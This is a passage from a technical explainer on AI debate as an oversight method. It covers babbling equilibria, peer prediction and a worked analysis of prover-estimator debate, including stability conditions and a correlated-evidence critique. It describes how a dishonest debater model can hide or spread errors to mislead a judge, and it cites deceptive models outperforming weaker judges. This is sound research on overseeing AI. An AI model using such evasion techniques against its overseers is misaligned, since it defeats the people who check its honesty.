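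On other questions, whoever speaks last has the advantage. Suppose the judge has to decide whether the software passed an odd number of tests, and expects almost every test to have failed. Each time a debater reveals a pass, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal the solution, or several turns if the explanation needs more than one fact.

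This suggests that a bad debate can be detected by running it again with the speaking order reversed. If skilled debaters would lead the judge to answer 0.2 in one order and 0.8 in the other, at least one of those answers is off by 0.3 or more. The speaking order makes no difference when each fact is an independent piece of evidence for or against the claim. Each debater then presents its strongest evidence, and the judge's error depends on the evidence they leave out.

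### When persuasion tells the judge nothing

Debaters in the feature model can only reveal true facts. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) studies a judge who can rely only on what the debaters say. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. The judge sees their initial answers and reasons, then the debate. Each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge sides with it.

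They conclude that such a debate has an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing beyond the initial statements. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The concept comes from the theory of cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify the message.

Whatever rule the judge uses, the verdict depends only on what the debaters say, so any two speeches produce the same payoffs whether the claim is true or false. If a pair of strategies is an equilibrium when the claim is true, it is also an equilibrium when the claim is false. The debaters can therefore give the same speeches in both cases, and the judge then learns nothing from them. A sensible judge can avoid doing worse than without a debate by ignoring it, but competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge will do better.

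The result rests on four assumptions:

- The debaters care only about the verdict, and the verdict depends only on what they say.
- They can say anything at no cost.
- Each message can shift the judge's belief by only a limited amount.
- The judge uses all the available information optimally.

It also concerns the worst equilibrium. Chen and colleagues accept that informative equilibria exist too and cite earlier experiments in which competitive debate helped judges.

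If the judge can verify a final fact, the assumption that the verdict depends only on words no longer holds. In the earlier example about prime numbers, Alice lost because the judge could check her claim that 15 was prime. Such checks make false statements risky, since a lie may lead to a check that the liar fails. If the check is conclusive, the assumption that evidence has limited weight no longer holds either. The debaters still care only about winning, and the judge still has to interpret the check correctly.

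Verification also makes it less important which equilibrium the debaters reach. Once the judge's rule is fixed, a given player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. So if an honest debater can guarantee itself a positive payoff by steering the debate to a decisive check, it gets at least that much in every equilibrium. But it has to know where to steer, and neither debater knows this when the argument is obfuscated.

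Chen and colleagues instead propose rewarding each debater according to how much its message reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, so both debaters can do well at the same time. They tested the idea on a benchmark of mistakes in answers written by language models, using instructions to the debaters instead of training. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, two models from 2024, averaged 83.5 out of 100 when told to collaborate and 62.1 when they competed. The better of the two scored 81.0 alone. The score gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms.

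It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the change in goals, because the collaborative version also checked quotations word for word and asked debaters to look for errors in their own claims. It improved on the better single model by only about 2.5 points. A more basic problem with using the proposal as a training reward is that a trainer could calculate the payoff only for questions whose answers are already known, while debate is meant for questions that people can't judge reliably.

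### Designing the rule that picks the winner

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) keeps the competition but changes how the judge decides. It treats the decision as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and designs the rules of a game to produce it. The judge announces a rule in advance, and each debater picks the argument most likely to win under it. The debaters can use only arguments that the facts allow, so their arguments aren't pure cheap talk.

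In one example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually been followed by higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past cases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has 32. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases. Each submits four supporting cases, and the politician has time to check all eight. Both economists can easily find four, so the politician seems to learn nothing from the submissions.

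The politician can learn more by first announcing a random ranking of all possible submissions and letting the higher-ranked one win. If each economist submitted only one case, the side with 32 cases would have the top-ranked one 80% of the time. With four cases per submission, that side has 35,960 possible submissions and the other side has 70, so the side with more evidence wins about 99.8% of the time. At +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its expected payoff is about +0.996, even though the ranking has nothing to do with wages.

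This works because the side that is right has more true examples, which isn't always the case. A faulty program may contain thousands of functions that work and only one that doesn't, and the same ranking would then favour the debater who says the program is fine. Finding a perfect rule can also be hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that, even with a full list of possible situations and available arguments, deciding whether any rule always picks the right winner is NP-complete, a kind of problem for which no fast method is known.

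### Paying for answers that predict other answers

A method called peer prediction does without a winner. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it from research on collecting honest answers from crowds. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give the answer it gave, first without any help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is

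log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

An answer that raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50% earns a reward of log 2, or about +0.69. If the estimate falls to 12.5%, the reward is −0.69. The participants take turns in both roles. They can all earn positive scores, so their payoffs are not zero-sum.

The idea is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. If all the answers are uninformative, everyone scores zero, so babbling no longer scores as well as honesty.

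Other equilibria can still have equally high payoffs. If all participants swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as accurately. The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that, with a large and varied enough pool of participants and experts, a participant can gain at most a small amount by answering dishonestly.

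Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful. Retraining it on peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. When models acted as ordinary judges of deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, they did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

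In these theorems, a model is honest if it reports the answer it believes, even if that answer is false. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share.

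## Payments in every round, and why the honest prover comes out ahead

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the payoffs zero-sum but divide them into a series of payments, one before the debate begins and one in each round, instead of relying on a single verdict at the end. They also make Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. In the recursive debates described earlier, Bob had to pick the subclaim that contained the flaw, and he failed when nobody could find it. Now he only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice picks the one to examine.

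In the code-review example, a reviewer who can't find a bug in a large pull request may still have a good idea of where bugs are likely. As an estimator, he reports that idea as a set of probabilities. If Alice thinks he is too pessimistic about some function, she can pick that function and show that it works.

### The rules

The designer chooses the number d of successive splits and the stability parameter ρ, and sets the reward ratio r to 1/ρ. The rounds run from d down to 0.

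The debate opens with three steps:

1. Alice answers whether the claim is true or false.
2. Bob states his probability p that it is true.
3. The protocol draws "true" with probability p and "false" otherwise. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives r^(d+1). If it doesn't, she receives nothing.

If Alice answers "true" and Bob gives the claim a probability of 70%, her expected payment is 0.7 × r^(d+1). Neither debater controls the random draw.

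Each round k, from d down to 1, then has six steps:

1. Alice calls Bob's estimate p too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A simple rule that both debaters know turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, for example "true if more than half of them are true".
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, which means a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
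4. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution and applies the rule to it. The outcome is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".
5. Alice receives r^k × call × (outcome − p), and Bob loses the same amount.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. The probability that Bob's joint distribution gives to that subclaim becomes the new p.

In round 0, human judgement replaces Bob's distribution. Alice makes a final call on p. A fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, then supplies the piece of evidence the claim is about, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the debate. The judge decides whether the claim holds, and Alice receives call × (judgement − p). This payment has full weight because r^0 = 1.

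| Payment to Alice | Formula | Largest amount if ρ = 4 and d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | r^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | r² × call × (outcome − p) | 1/16 |
| Round 1 | r × call × (outcome − p) | 1/4 |
| Round 0 | call × (judgement − p) | 1 |

Alice's payoff is the sum of all these payments. The paper's summary of the protocol leaves the initial reward out of the final total, but both proofs include it. With the numbers in the table, the total can reach about 1.33, which is outside the −1 to +1 range in the formal definition of a debate. Dividing every payment by the same number would fix this without changing anyone's incentives.

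The payments in the middle rounds test whether Bob is consistent. Suppose he assigned a claim a 60% probability and Alice called that too low. She presents her subclaims, and Bob's probabilities for them imply a 90% probability for the claim. Alice then expects to gain 0.3 × r^k, and she would expect to lose that amount if she had called the estimate too high. Nobody has to know whether the claim is true to make this payment, because it compares two of Bob's statements. The judge is needed only in round 0, for one small claim.

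With twelve subclaims, Bob's joint distribution has to cover 4,096 combinations, but it lets him express linked doubts. For example, he can say that exactly two of twelve studies are flawed but that he has no idea which two. A dishonest Bob can use this flexibility to his advantage.

### When the guarantee applies

The first condition is that the strategies available to Alice in training include one that correctly answers the original question and every subclaim in its argument, and supplies the right evidence at the bottom. This includes subclaims that a particular debate never reaches. An honest Alice has to find the estimate where Bob is furthest from the truth, which is easy if she knows all the answers and may be impossible if she doesn't.

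In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, Irving explains why this condition matters. Algebraic techniques can rewrite a problem so that its answer depends on many separate values. An argument based on these values would look very robust, since a few mistakes couldn't overturn it. But Alice may be unable to work out the values, and then she can't defend the argument.

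The second condition is ρ-stability, which limits how much damage small errors can do. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims and M(z) the answer that the rule derives from them. Now replace z with randomly drawn answers z′, where each individual answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such way of drawing z′,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

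With ρ = 4, for example, if the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 5%, these errors change the answer to the claim with probability at most 20%. The errors can be correlated in any way, because the condition limits only how often each answer is wrong. The inequality must hold at every split the debate could reach. If some set of wrong answers would change the result, ρ must be at least 1, since those answers might all be wrong together with probability ε.

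The theorem allows both conditions to fail on some questions. If each holds for all but a fraction γ of the questions, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1).

If each condition fails on 1% of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98% of them. The expected payoff is an average over only the protocol's random draws, so the bound holds for each covered question separately.

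The guarantee holds even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. It also covers an honest Alice arguing that a claim is false. She answers "false", calls Bob's estimate too high, and earns at least the same amount.

### A debate about twelve studies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem without working through a complete debate. The following example is an original calculation based on their formulas.

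The claim is that more than half of twelve studies found a drug effective, and eight of them did. Each study took place at twelve hospitals and counts as positive if patients improved at more than six of them. In each positive study, patients improved at eight hospitals, and in each of the other four studies they improved at four. The judge can check the result from one hospital. The claim therefore splits into q = 12 subclaims, each of which splits into 12 more, so the argument has depth d = 2 and rests on 144 hospital results.

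Its stability parameter is 4. To overturn the claim, the number of positive studies must fall to six, so at least two of the eight positive studies must be wrong. If Bob's distribution overturns the claim with probability f, the expected number of errors among those eight studies is at least 2f. It is at most 8ε if each study is wrong with probability at most ε. So 2f ≤ 8ε, which gives f ≤ 4ε.

The same argument applies to the hospitals in a positive study. A negative study is a little more robust, because three of the eight hospitals without an improvement would have to be wrong, so f is at most 8ε/3.

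Suppose first that Bob is honest and knows all the answers. Alice says the claim is true, and Bob gives it a probability of 1. The draw matches her answer, so she receives r³ = 1/64. She calls Bob's estimate too low in every round, but each comparison gives 1 − 1 = 0. Her payoff is therefore exactly 1/64, or about 0.016, the amount the theorem guarantees.

Now suppose Bob gives the true claim a probability of 0. The draw is always "false", so Alice loses the initial reward. She calls his estimate too low and lists the twelve studies. Bob wants to avoid paying her in round 2, so his new probabilities must also make the claim false. He says that exactly two of the eight positive studies are really negative, with every pair equally likely. The count of positive studies is then always six, and Alice receives 0 − 0 = 0.

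But Bob has now given each positive study a probability of 3/4, when the right answer is 1. Alice chooses one of them and calls the estimate too low. To stay consistent, Bob has to make this study positive with probability 3/4. He tells the truth about its hospitals with probability 3/4, and otherwise says that two of the eight hospitals with an improvement, chosen at random, didn't have one. The expected payment in round 1 is zero.

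Each of those eight hospitals is now among the supposedly wrong results with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Alice chooses one and again calls the estimate too low. The judge confirms that patients improved there, and Bob's estimate was 15/16, so Alice receives 1/16 at full weight. Bob's estimates were off by 1, then by 1/4, then by 1/16. He avoided paying 1/64 at the start, but the 1/16 he paid at the end is four times as much.

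Bob can't save anything by changing when he stops lying. The table gives Alice's expected payments after Bob has denied her claim, when the initial reward is already lost.

| What Bob does next | Round 2 | Round 1 | Round 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth about the studies | +1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Hides the error among the studies, then tells the truth about the hospitals | 0 | +1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
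| Hides the error until the end | 0 | 0 | +1/16 | 1/16 |
| Hides the error among the studies, then denies that the chosen study was positive | 0 | −3/16 | +1/4 | 1/16 |

In the last row, Bob wins something in round 1 by telling a bigger lie. He had given the study a probability of 3/4 and now insists that two of its positive hospital results are wrong, which would make the outcome always 0. Alice, who called his estimate too low, loses 1/4 × 3/4. But this lie leaves a larger error in the hospital results, so in round 0 she gets back everything she lost, plus 1/16.

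These are Bob's best cases, because his doubts are perfectly linked. If he doubted the studies independently, giving each positive study a 3/4 chance of being positive and each negative one no chance, at least seven would still come out positive about 37% of the time. Alice would then expect to collect about another 0.02 in round 2.

### Why Bob cannot profit from an error

Brown-Cohen and Irving explain the general idea. If Bob lies about the main claim, then at some point he starts telling the truth, or the judge does at the end. An Alice who has been truthful throughout collects a reward in that round. Brown-Cohen and Irving were describing the 2025 version of the protocol. The July 2026 paper corrects that version's definition of stability, but the idea still holds. A full proof must also show that Bob can't gain more before that round than he loses in it.

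In the proof, Alice follows a simple strategy. She always answers truthfully. She calls Bob's estimate too low if the claim under debate is true and too high if it is false, so she never uses the "about right" call. She chooses the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth.

Let ε_(d+1) be the error in Bob's first estimate, and let ε_k be the largest error in his probabilities for the subclaims of round k. An honest Bob who makes no errors pays Alice only r^(d+1). We want to know how much better Bob can do than that.

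At the start, the draw goes against Alice with probability ε_(d+1). This saves Bob r^(d+1) × ε_(d+1) on average.

In round k, suppose the claim under debate is true. Alice chose it because Bob's error was largest there, or it is the original claim, so in either case his estimate is 1 − ε_(k+1). Stability ensures that the outcome drawn from his new distribution is 1 with a probability of at least 1 − ρε_k. Alice called his estimate too low and therefore expects at least

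r^k × [(1 − ρε_k) − (1 − ε_(k+1))] = r^k × (ε_(k+1) − ρε_k).

Bob gains at most the negative of this, which is r^k × (ρε_k − ε_(k+1)). If the claim is false, Alice makes the opposite call and the same bound holds.

Round 0 concerns one of the subclaims from round 1, so the error there is ε_1. Human judgement gives the right answer, and Bob loses ε_1. His total gain compared with making no errors is therefore at most

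r^(d+1)ε_(d+1) + Σ r^k(ρε_k − ε_(k+1)) − ε_1,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to d. The paper prints the last term as +ε_0, a slip in both the sign and the index, although it arrives at the right total.

Because r = 1/ρ, the product r^k × ρ equals r^(k−1), and nearly everything cancels. With d = 2, the expression is

r³ε_3 + (rε_2 − r²ε_3) + (ε_1 − rε_2) − ε_1 = (r³ − r²)ε_3.

The same cancellation for any number of splits leaves

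(r^(d+1) − r^d) × ε_(d+1).

Since r is at most 1, this is never positive. Bob can't gain from any combination of errors, and an honest Alice always gets at least r^(d+1), which is 1/ρ^(d+1).

The cancellation reflects how the value of Bob's error to Alice changes from round to round. Before round k, the error is worth r^k × ε_(k+1) to her, the amount she would collect if he told the truth in that round. Bob can gain something in round k by being evasive or telling a new lie, but the value of his error then rises by at least as much. In round 0 he has to pay the full value. He therefore loses at least r^d × ε_(d+1), the value of his first error before round d. This is at least as much as the initial reward he saved.

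The proof assumes nothing about Bob's computing power. More power would not help him hide a flaw from Alice, because she already knows every answer and he has to publish his estimates before she chooses a subclaim. At most, it would help him avoid errors, and Alice would still have the initial reward.

It also makes no difference whether Bob is lying or just doesn't know. In the twelve-study example, Alice's expected payoff is at least

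1/64 + (3/64) × ε_3.

If Bob gives the true claim a probability of 70% because he is unsure, his error is 0.3, and Alice can expect a payoff of at least 0.03 for knowing more than he does.

The formula contains only Bob's error about the original claim, so he may break even when he lies about something else. Suppose he accepts that the drug claim is true but says that two of the positive studies are wrong. Against the strategy in the proof, he wins 1/16 in round 2, hides the remaining errors in round 1, and loses 1/16 in round 0. Alice is left with 1/64. She could do better by calling his correct first estimate "about right". She would lose nothing in round 2 and still win 1/16 in round 0, for a payoff of 5/64.

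### Why later rounds must pay more

Bob can shrink an error at every split by spreading it over several subclaims. With ρ = 4, an error of 1 in the main claim becomes 1/4 in each positive study and 1/16 in each positive hospital result, and this costs him nothing on average. To stop him from profiting, the payment for an error of a given size has to quadruple each round. Errors of 1 in round 2, 1/4 in round 1 and 1/16 in round 0 are then each worth 1/16 to Alice.

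If every payment had a weight of 1, an honest Bob would pay Alice 1 at the start, while a Bob who denied her true claim and hid the error would pay only 1/16 at the end. He would save 15/16 by lying, so training would teach him to deny true claims.

This would affect Alice too, because the initial reward depends only on whether she agrees with Bob. If Bob denied true claims, Alice would receive the full initial reward of 1 for denying them too, but only 1/16 for answering honestly. The initial reward encourages correct answers only if Bob's estimate is accurate, and the larger payments in later rounds give him a reason to make it accurate.

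The derivation can be repeated for any set of weights. Bob can't profit from errors in the subclaims as long as each round from d − 1 to 0 has at least ρ times the weight of the previous one. The initial reward can be as large as the weight of round d, but if the two are equal, Bob loses nothing by denying a true claim and hiding the error well. If the initial reward is smaller by a factor of ρ, and ρ is above 1, he loses something whenever his first estimate is wrong.

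A smaller reward ratio would also work, but it would reduce Alice's guaranteed payoff. With a ratio of 1/8 instead of 1/4, Bob would lose more at each split by hiding an error, but an honest Alice would be guaranteed only 1/512. In the twelve-study example, 1/4 is the largest ratio at which Bob can never profit from an error against the strategy in the proof.

### Individual debates and mistaken judges

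An honest Alice can lose an individual debate even when her expected payoff is positive. When Bob hides his error until the end of the twelve-study debate, the payment in round 1 averages zero, but it varies with the study drawn. Alice gains 1/16 if the study is positive, which happens three times out of four, and loses 3/16 otherwise. With the 1/16 she gained in round 0, her total is +1/8 in three quarters of the debates and −1/8 in the rest. The average is 1/16, but a trainer who looked at only one debate might conclude that she had done badly.

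The win-or-lose protocol from Li and colleagues handles the same class of stable arguments without this problem, because an honest Alice wins every debate. Bob picks a subclaim at random, as in the earlier list-of-papers example, but with probabilities based on how much the claim depends on each one.

The full weight of round 0 also makes prover-estimator debate sensitive to the judge's mistakes. The theorem assumes that human judgement is always right about the smallest claims. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a correct hospital result 2% of the time, and Bob has honestly given it a probability of 1. If Alice follows the strategy in the proof, she calls this estimate too low and loses 0.02 on average in round 0. That is more than the 1/64 she received at the start, so her expected payoff becomes slightly negative.

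She could avoid this loss by calling the estimate "about right" whenever it is close enough to the truth. Bob could then make small errors without being challenged, so she would give up part of the guaranteed payoff in exchange for protection against the judge's mistakes.

### What goes wrong without stability

The same payments can leave an honest Alice with a loss if her argument is too fragile for them. Suppose all twelve studies must be positive for the claim to be true, and patients must have improved at all twelve hospitals for a study to be positive. All 144 results are positive, so the claim is true. But a single wrong subclaim would overturn the conclusion it supports, so ρ is really 12, while the designer has set r to 1/4.

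Bob first accepts the claim and pays Alice 1/64. He then says that one of the twelve studies is negative but he doesn't know which. Alice, following the strategy in the proof, has called his first estimate too low, so she loses 1/16. Every study still has a probability of 11/12. She chooses one, and Bob says that one of its twelve hospital results is wrong, again without saying which. This costs her 1/4 × 11/12, or about 0.23. In round 0 she gains only 1/12, because Bob's estimate for any single hospital is nearly right. Her expected payoff is

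1/64 − 1/16 − 11/48 + 1/12 ≈ −0.19.

All her statements were true, and she knew the answer to every subclaim. She could avoid risking a loss by calling each of Bob's estimates "about right" until the last round. But then he could deny her claim at the start and tell the truth after that, and she would earn nothing.

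## Which honest arguments qualify for the guarantee

The guaranteed payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1) is useful only if ρ is small for the arguments that honest debaters need to make. The size of ρ depends mainly on how many subclaims have to be wrong before the conclusion changes.

### Majorities and chains

In the example of the twelve studies, eight were positive, and two of those had to be wrong for the claim to lose its majority, so ρ = 8/2 = 4. In general, if p studies are positive and at least m of them must be wrong to overturn the claim, ρ = p/m.

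The table gives original calculations for arguments with two successive splits, assuming that no other split is more fragile than the one shown and that the designer has set ρ to match.

| What the claim needs | What is true | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Alice's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 12 | All 12 hold | 6 | 2 | 0.125 |
| More than half of 12 | 10 hold | 4 | 2.5 | 0.064 |
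| More than half of 12 | 8 hold | 2 | 4 | 0.016 |
| More than half of 12 | 7 hold | 1 | 7 | 0.003 |
| All 12 | All 12 hold | 1 | 12 | 0.0006 |

Checking subclaims at random would expose a single hidden flaw with probability 1/144, or about 0.007. The protocol guarantees more than this when eight studies are positive, but less when only seven are. An argument that rests on a bare majority is almost as fragile as one in which every step has to hold.

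Arguments of the latter kind are chains, as mathematical proofs and computer programs often are. For a chain of q steps, ρ equals q, because Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Under that claim, each step is wrong with probability only 1/q, but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

If each step of the chain splits into q smaller steps, d times over, the argument has N = q^d individual steps. Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/q^(d+1), which is 1/(N × q). Even when q = 2, this is 1/(2N), half the chance of finding the flaw by checking one of the N steps at random. The designer could raise the initial reward, as described earlier, but only far enough to bring the guaranteed payoff up to 1/N, so for chains the protocol's guarantee is no better than random checking.

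Defending a true claim that some part of an argument fails is easier than defending a true claim that every part holds. Suppose only eleven of a program's twelve functions work, and Alice says that the program is faulty. The claim that all twelve work can come out true only if Bob's distribution is wrong about the faulty function, so ρ is 1 for that split. The theorem still requires the designer's ρ to cover the splits inside the eleven working functions, because the debate might reach them.

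### Fractional block sensitivity

The smallest ρ for a split equals its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. Suppose Bob may doubt each subclaim by at most one percentage point, but can link his doubts so that several subclaims are wrong together. Fractional block sensitivity is the most doubt, in percentage points, that he can produce about the conclusion this way.

With a chain of twelve true steps, he can put one point on each possibility that only one particular step is wrong, for a total of 12 points. With eight positive studies out of twelve, he has to make two of the positive ones wrong at once. There are 28 such pairs, and each positive study belongs to seven of them, so he can put a seventh of a point on each pair, for a total of 4 points. If a claim needs only one true subclaim and three are true, all three have to be wrong together, so he gets 1 point.

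For the formula, call a set of subclaims a block if reversing all their answers at once would change the conclusion. Give each block B a weight w_B of zero or more. Then ρ is the largest possible value of

Σ w_B, summed over all blocks,

provided that, for every subclaim i,

Σ w_B, summed over the blocks that contain i, is at most 1.

Proving the equivalence takes two steps. First, given any permitted weights, Bob can reverse exactly the answers in block B with probability ε × w_B, as long as ε is small enough that these probabilities add up to at most 1. Each answer is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε × Σ w_B. Second, dividing each block's probability by ε turns any distribution Bob might choose back into weights. The conclusion is therefore wrong with probability at most ε times the largest sum of weights, so that sum is ρ.

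The word "fractional" refers to the weights, which needn't be whole numbers. If ten of the twelve studies are positive, four of them have to be wrong for the argument to fail. Ten studies contain only two separate groups of four, but overlapping groups with fractional weights can have a total weight of 2.5.

An upper limit on ρ is also easy to calculate. If at least m of the q subclaims must be wrong to change the conclusion, ρ is at most q/m. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared stability with the sensitivity analyses that scientists run when they combine studies, dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. A similar test here would reverse one answer at a time. If no single reversal changes the conclusion, m is at least 2, so ρ is at most q/2.

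### An honest prover who loses

In the twelve-study chain described earlier, an honest Alice ended with a loss because the designer had underestimated ρ. The payments are easier to follow in a smaller example, also an original calculation. A claim depends on all four of its subclaims, and each subclaim depends on all four of its own. All of them are true. The real ρ is 4, but the designer has set the protocol for ρ = 2, so the reward ratio is 1/2. Alice follows the strategy in the completeness proof and says that every estimate for a true claim is too low.

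Bob begins by telling the truth. In each later round, he picks one of the four subclaims uniformly at random and says that only that one is false.

| Stage | Bob's estimate for the current claim | Result | Payment to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 1 | The draw matches her answer | +1/8 |
| Round 2 | 1 | One subclaim comes out false, so the claim does too | −1/4 |
| Round 1 | 3/4 | The same happens again | −3/8 |
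| Round 0 | 3/4 | The judge finds the last subclaim true | +1/4 |

Her total is 1/8 − 1/4 − 3/8 + 1/4 = −1/4. Bob's error is at most 1/4 for every subclaim Alice could choose, and a payment ratio of 2 is too small to make up for that.

As before, Alice could avoid this loss by calling Bob's estimates "about right". But working backwards through the rounds shows that if Bob sees each call before he replies, no pattern of calls guarantees her a positive payoff.

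With ρ correctly set to 4, the same moves by Bob would give her 1/64 − 1/16 − 3/16 + 1/4 = 1/64, which is exactly the payoff the theorem guarantees. But the designer has to choose ρ before seeing the argument, and the same value applies to robust arguments too. Raising ρ from 2 to 4 extends the guarantee to the chain but lowers it for every argument with two splits, from 1/8 to 1/64.

### Two definitions of stability

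The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability differently. Bob gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time, each conditional on the answers drawn for the earlier ones. An argument was stable if changing every conditional probability by less than ε changed the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, with ρ below 1.

The reward ratio was also different, at ε(1 − ρ)/4. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, each round paid 80 times as much as the one before. The proof needed such steep increases so that the payment in the round where Alice caught Bob would outweigh everything she might have lost earlier. The proof guaranteed an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least (1 − ε)/n, where n is the length of the question, for arguments split to a suitable depth.

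The newer definition of ρ-stability, given earlier, instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning each answer's overall probability of being wrong, whatever the other answers are.

In their account of the 2025 protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, a stable argument should make him believe the main claim with, say, 95%. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and all three are. If Bob's conditional probabilities are all within 10 percentage points of the truth, he must give the claim a probability of at least about 97%. The argument easily passes the 2025 test with ρ = 1/2.

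Now suppose he gives each of the three pairs of subclaims a 5% chance of being wrong together. Each subclaim still has a 90% chance of being true, but the claim's probability falls to 85%. The old definition didn't cover this distribution, because if the first subclaim is false, the second is false with probability 1/2. Under the new definition, ρ for this argument is 1.5.

Conditional probabilities also caused trouble in the rules, as a second original example shows. Suppose exactly one of four subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each an equal chance of being the false one, which is the best anyone can do. If the protocol draws "true" for the first three, his conditional probability that the fourth is true is 0. But the draws don't affect the facts, so the fourth subclaim is still true with probability 3/4.

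Under the 2025 rules, Alice could choose that subclaim, carry the estimate of 0 into the last round and call it too low. She would expect to gain 3/4 from an opponent whose estimates were as good as possible. Under the rules set out earlier, the protocol instead carries forward the overall probability that Bob's joint distribution gives to the subclaim. That estimate is 3/4, and she would expect to gain nothing.

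The newer condition is stricter because Bob can link his errors in any way, but more flexible because ρ no longer has to be below 1. Barnes had pointed out in the comments on the 2025 post that the old definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, including chains. The newer condition allows chains, but the guaranteed payoff is very small.

### Majority voting over independent evidence

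The 2025 version also claimed that fragile arguments could be made stable if each question left to human judgement had enough independent supporting evidence. The claim covered any argument that a computer could check efficiently with human judgement on some questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrated the general idea with the pull request. If the coding model supplies enough reliable tests, the reviewer may doubt any one of them and still accept that the code works.

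The construction came from John von Neumann, who had shown in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It replaced each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence and added further votes at every level of the argument. The number of pieces needed for each judgement grew exponentially with the number of levels. Each piece also had to be very likely to give the right answer even once the others were known.

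This result relies on the 2025 definition of stability. Voting doesn't create stability under the newer definition, which lets Bob link his errors in any way. Suppose again that a claim needs four true subclaims, but replace each subclaim with a majority vote over three pieces of evidence that all support it. Each answer can be wrong with probability up to 10%. An original calculation gives the largest chance that the conclusion is wrong.

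| How errors are related | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 11% |
| Linked in the worst way | 40% | 60% |

Voting helps a great deal if the errors are independent, but makes things worse if Bob can choose which errors occur together. A vote fails if two of its three pieces are wrong, and Bob can make this happen up to 15% of the time. Across four votes, this raises ρ from 4 to 6.

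*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 post about the 2025 theorem, explains how the independence assumption could fail. If all the evidence relies on one hidden source that is wrong 1% of the time, each piece has a 1% error rate, just as it would if the pieces were independent. The majority of five independent pieces would be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases, but with the shared source the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces Alice adds.

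Testing pieces one at a time can't reveal this problem. The post also shows that a weak connection is enough to limit the value of extra evidence. If k pieces have a correlation of c between their errors, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent pieces would. With a correlation of 0.01, this number never exceeds 100, even with billions of pieces. As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates and refusing to rely on a vote if it is too high. A patient dishonest prover could first build up a clean record. The author adds that nobody who works on debate protocols had checked the argument, but presents it as a formal account of a weakness that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged.

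The post accepts that the theorem is correct if its assumptions hold, and objects only to relying on independence. The guarantee of 1/ρ^(d+1) doesn't rely on independence, because the marginal definition allows for linked errors. That definition even allows for somewhat worse cases than the shared source. If a hidden problem makes a random selection of just over half the pieces fail, it can occur almost twice as often as one that makes them all fail, without raising any piece's error rate. The majority is then wrong nearly 2% of the time, which matches a ρ of nearly 2 for a large unanimous vote.

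Prover-estimator debate can reward a debater for an honest answer that doesn't settle the original question. Suppose people want to know whether a drug works, and Alice instead defends the claim that most of twelve studies found it effective. She may be right about the studies, but if all twelve used the same faulty blood test, the drug may still be useless. Someone has to establish by other means that the studies are good evidence that the drug works.

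### Barnes's objection

The larger dispute is about how much of the obfuscation problem remains. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes, who had described the problem in 2020 with Christiano, praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a little misleading.

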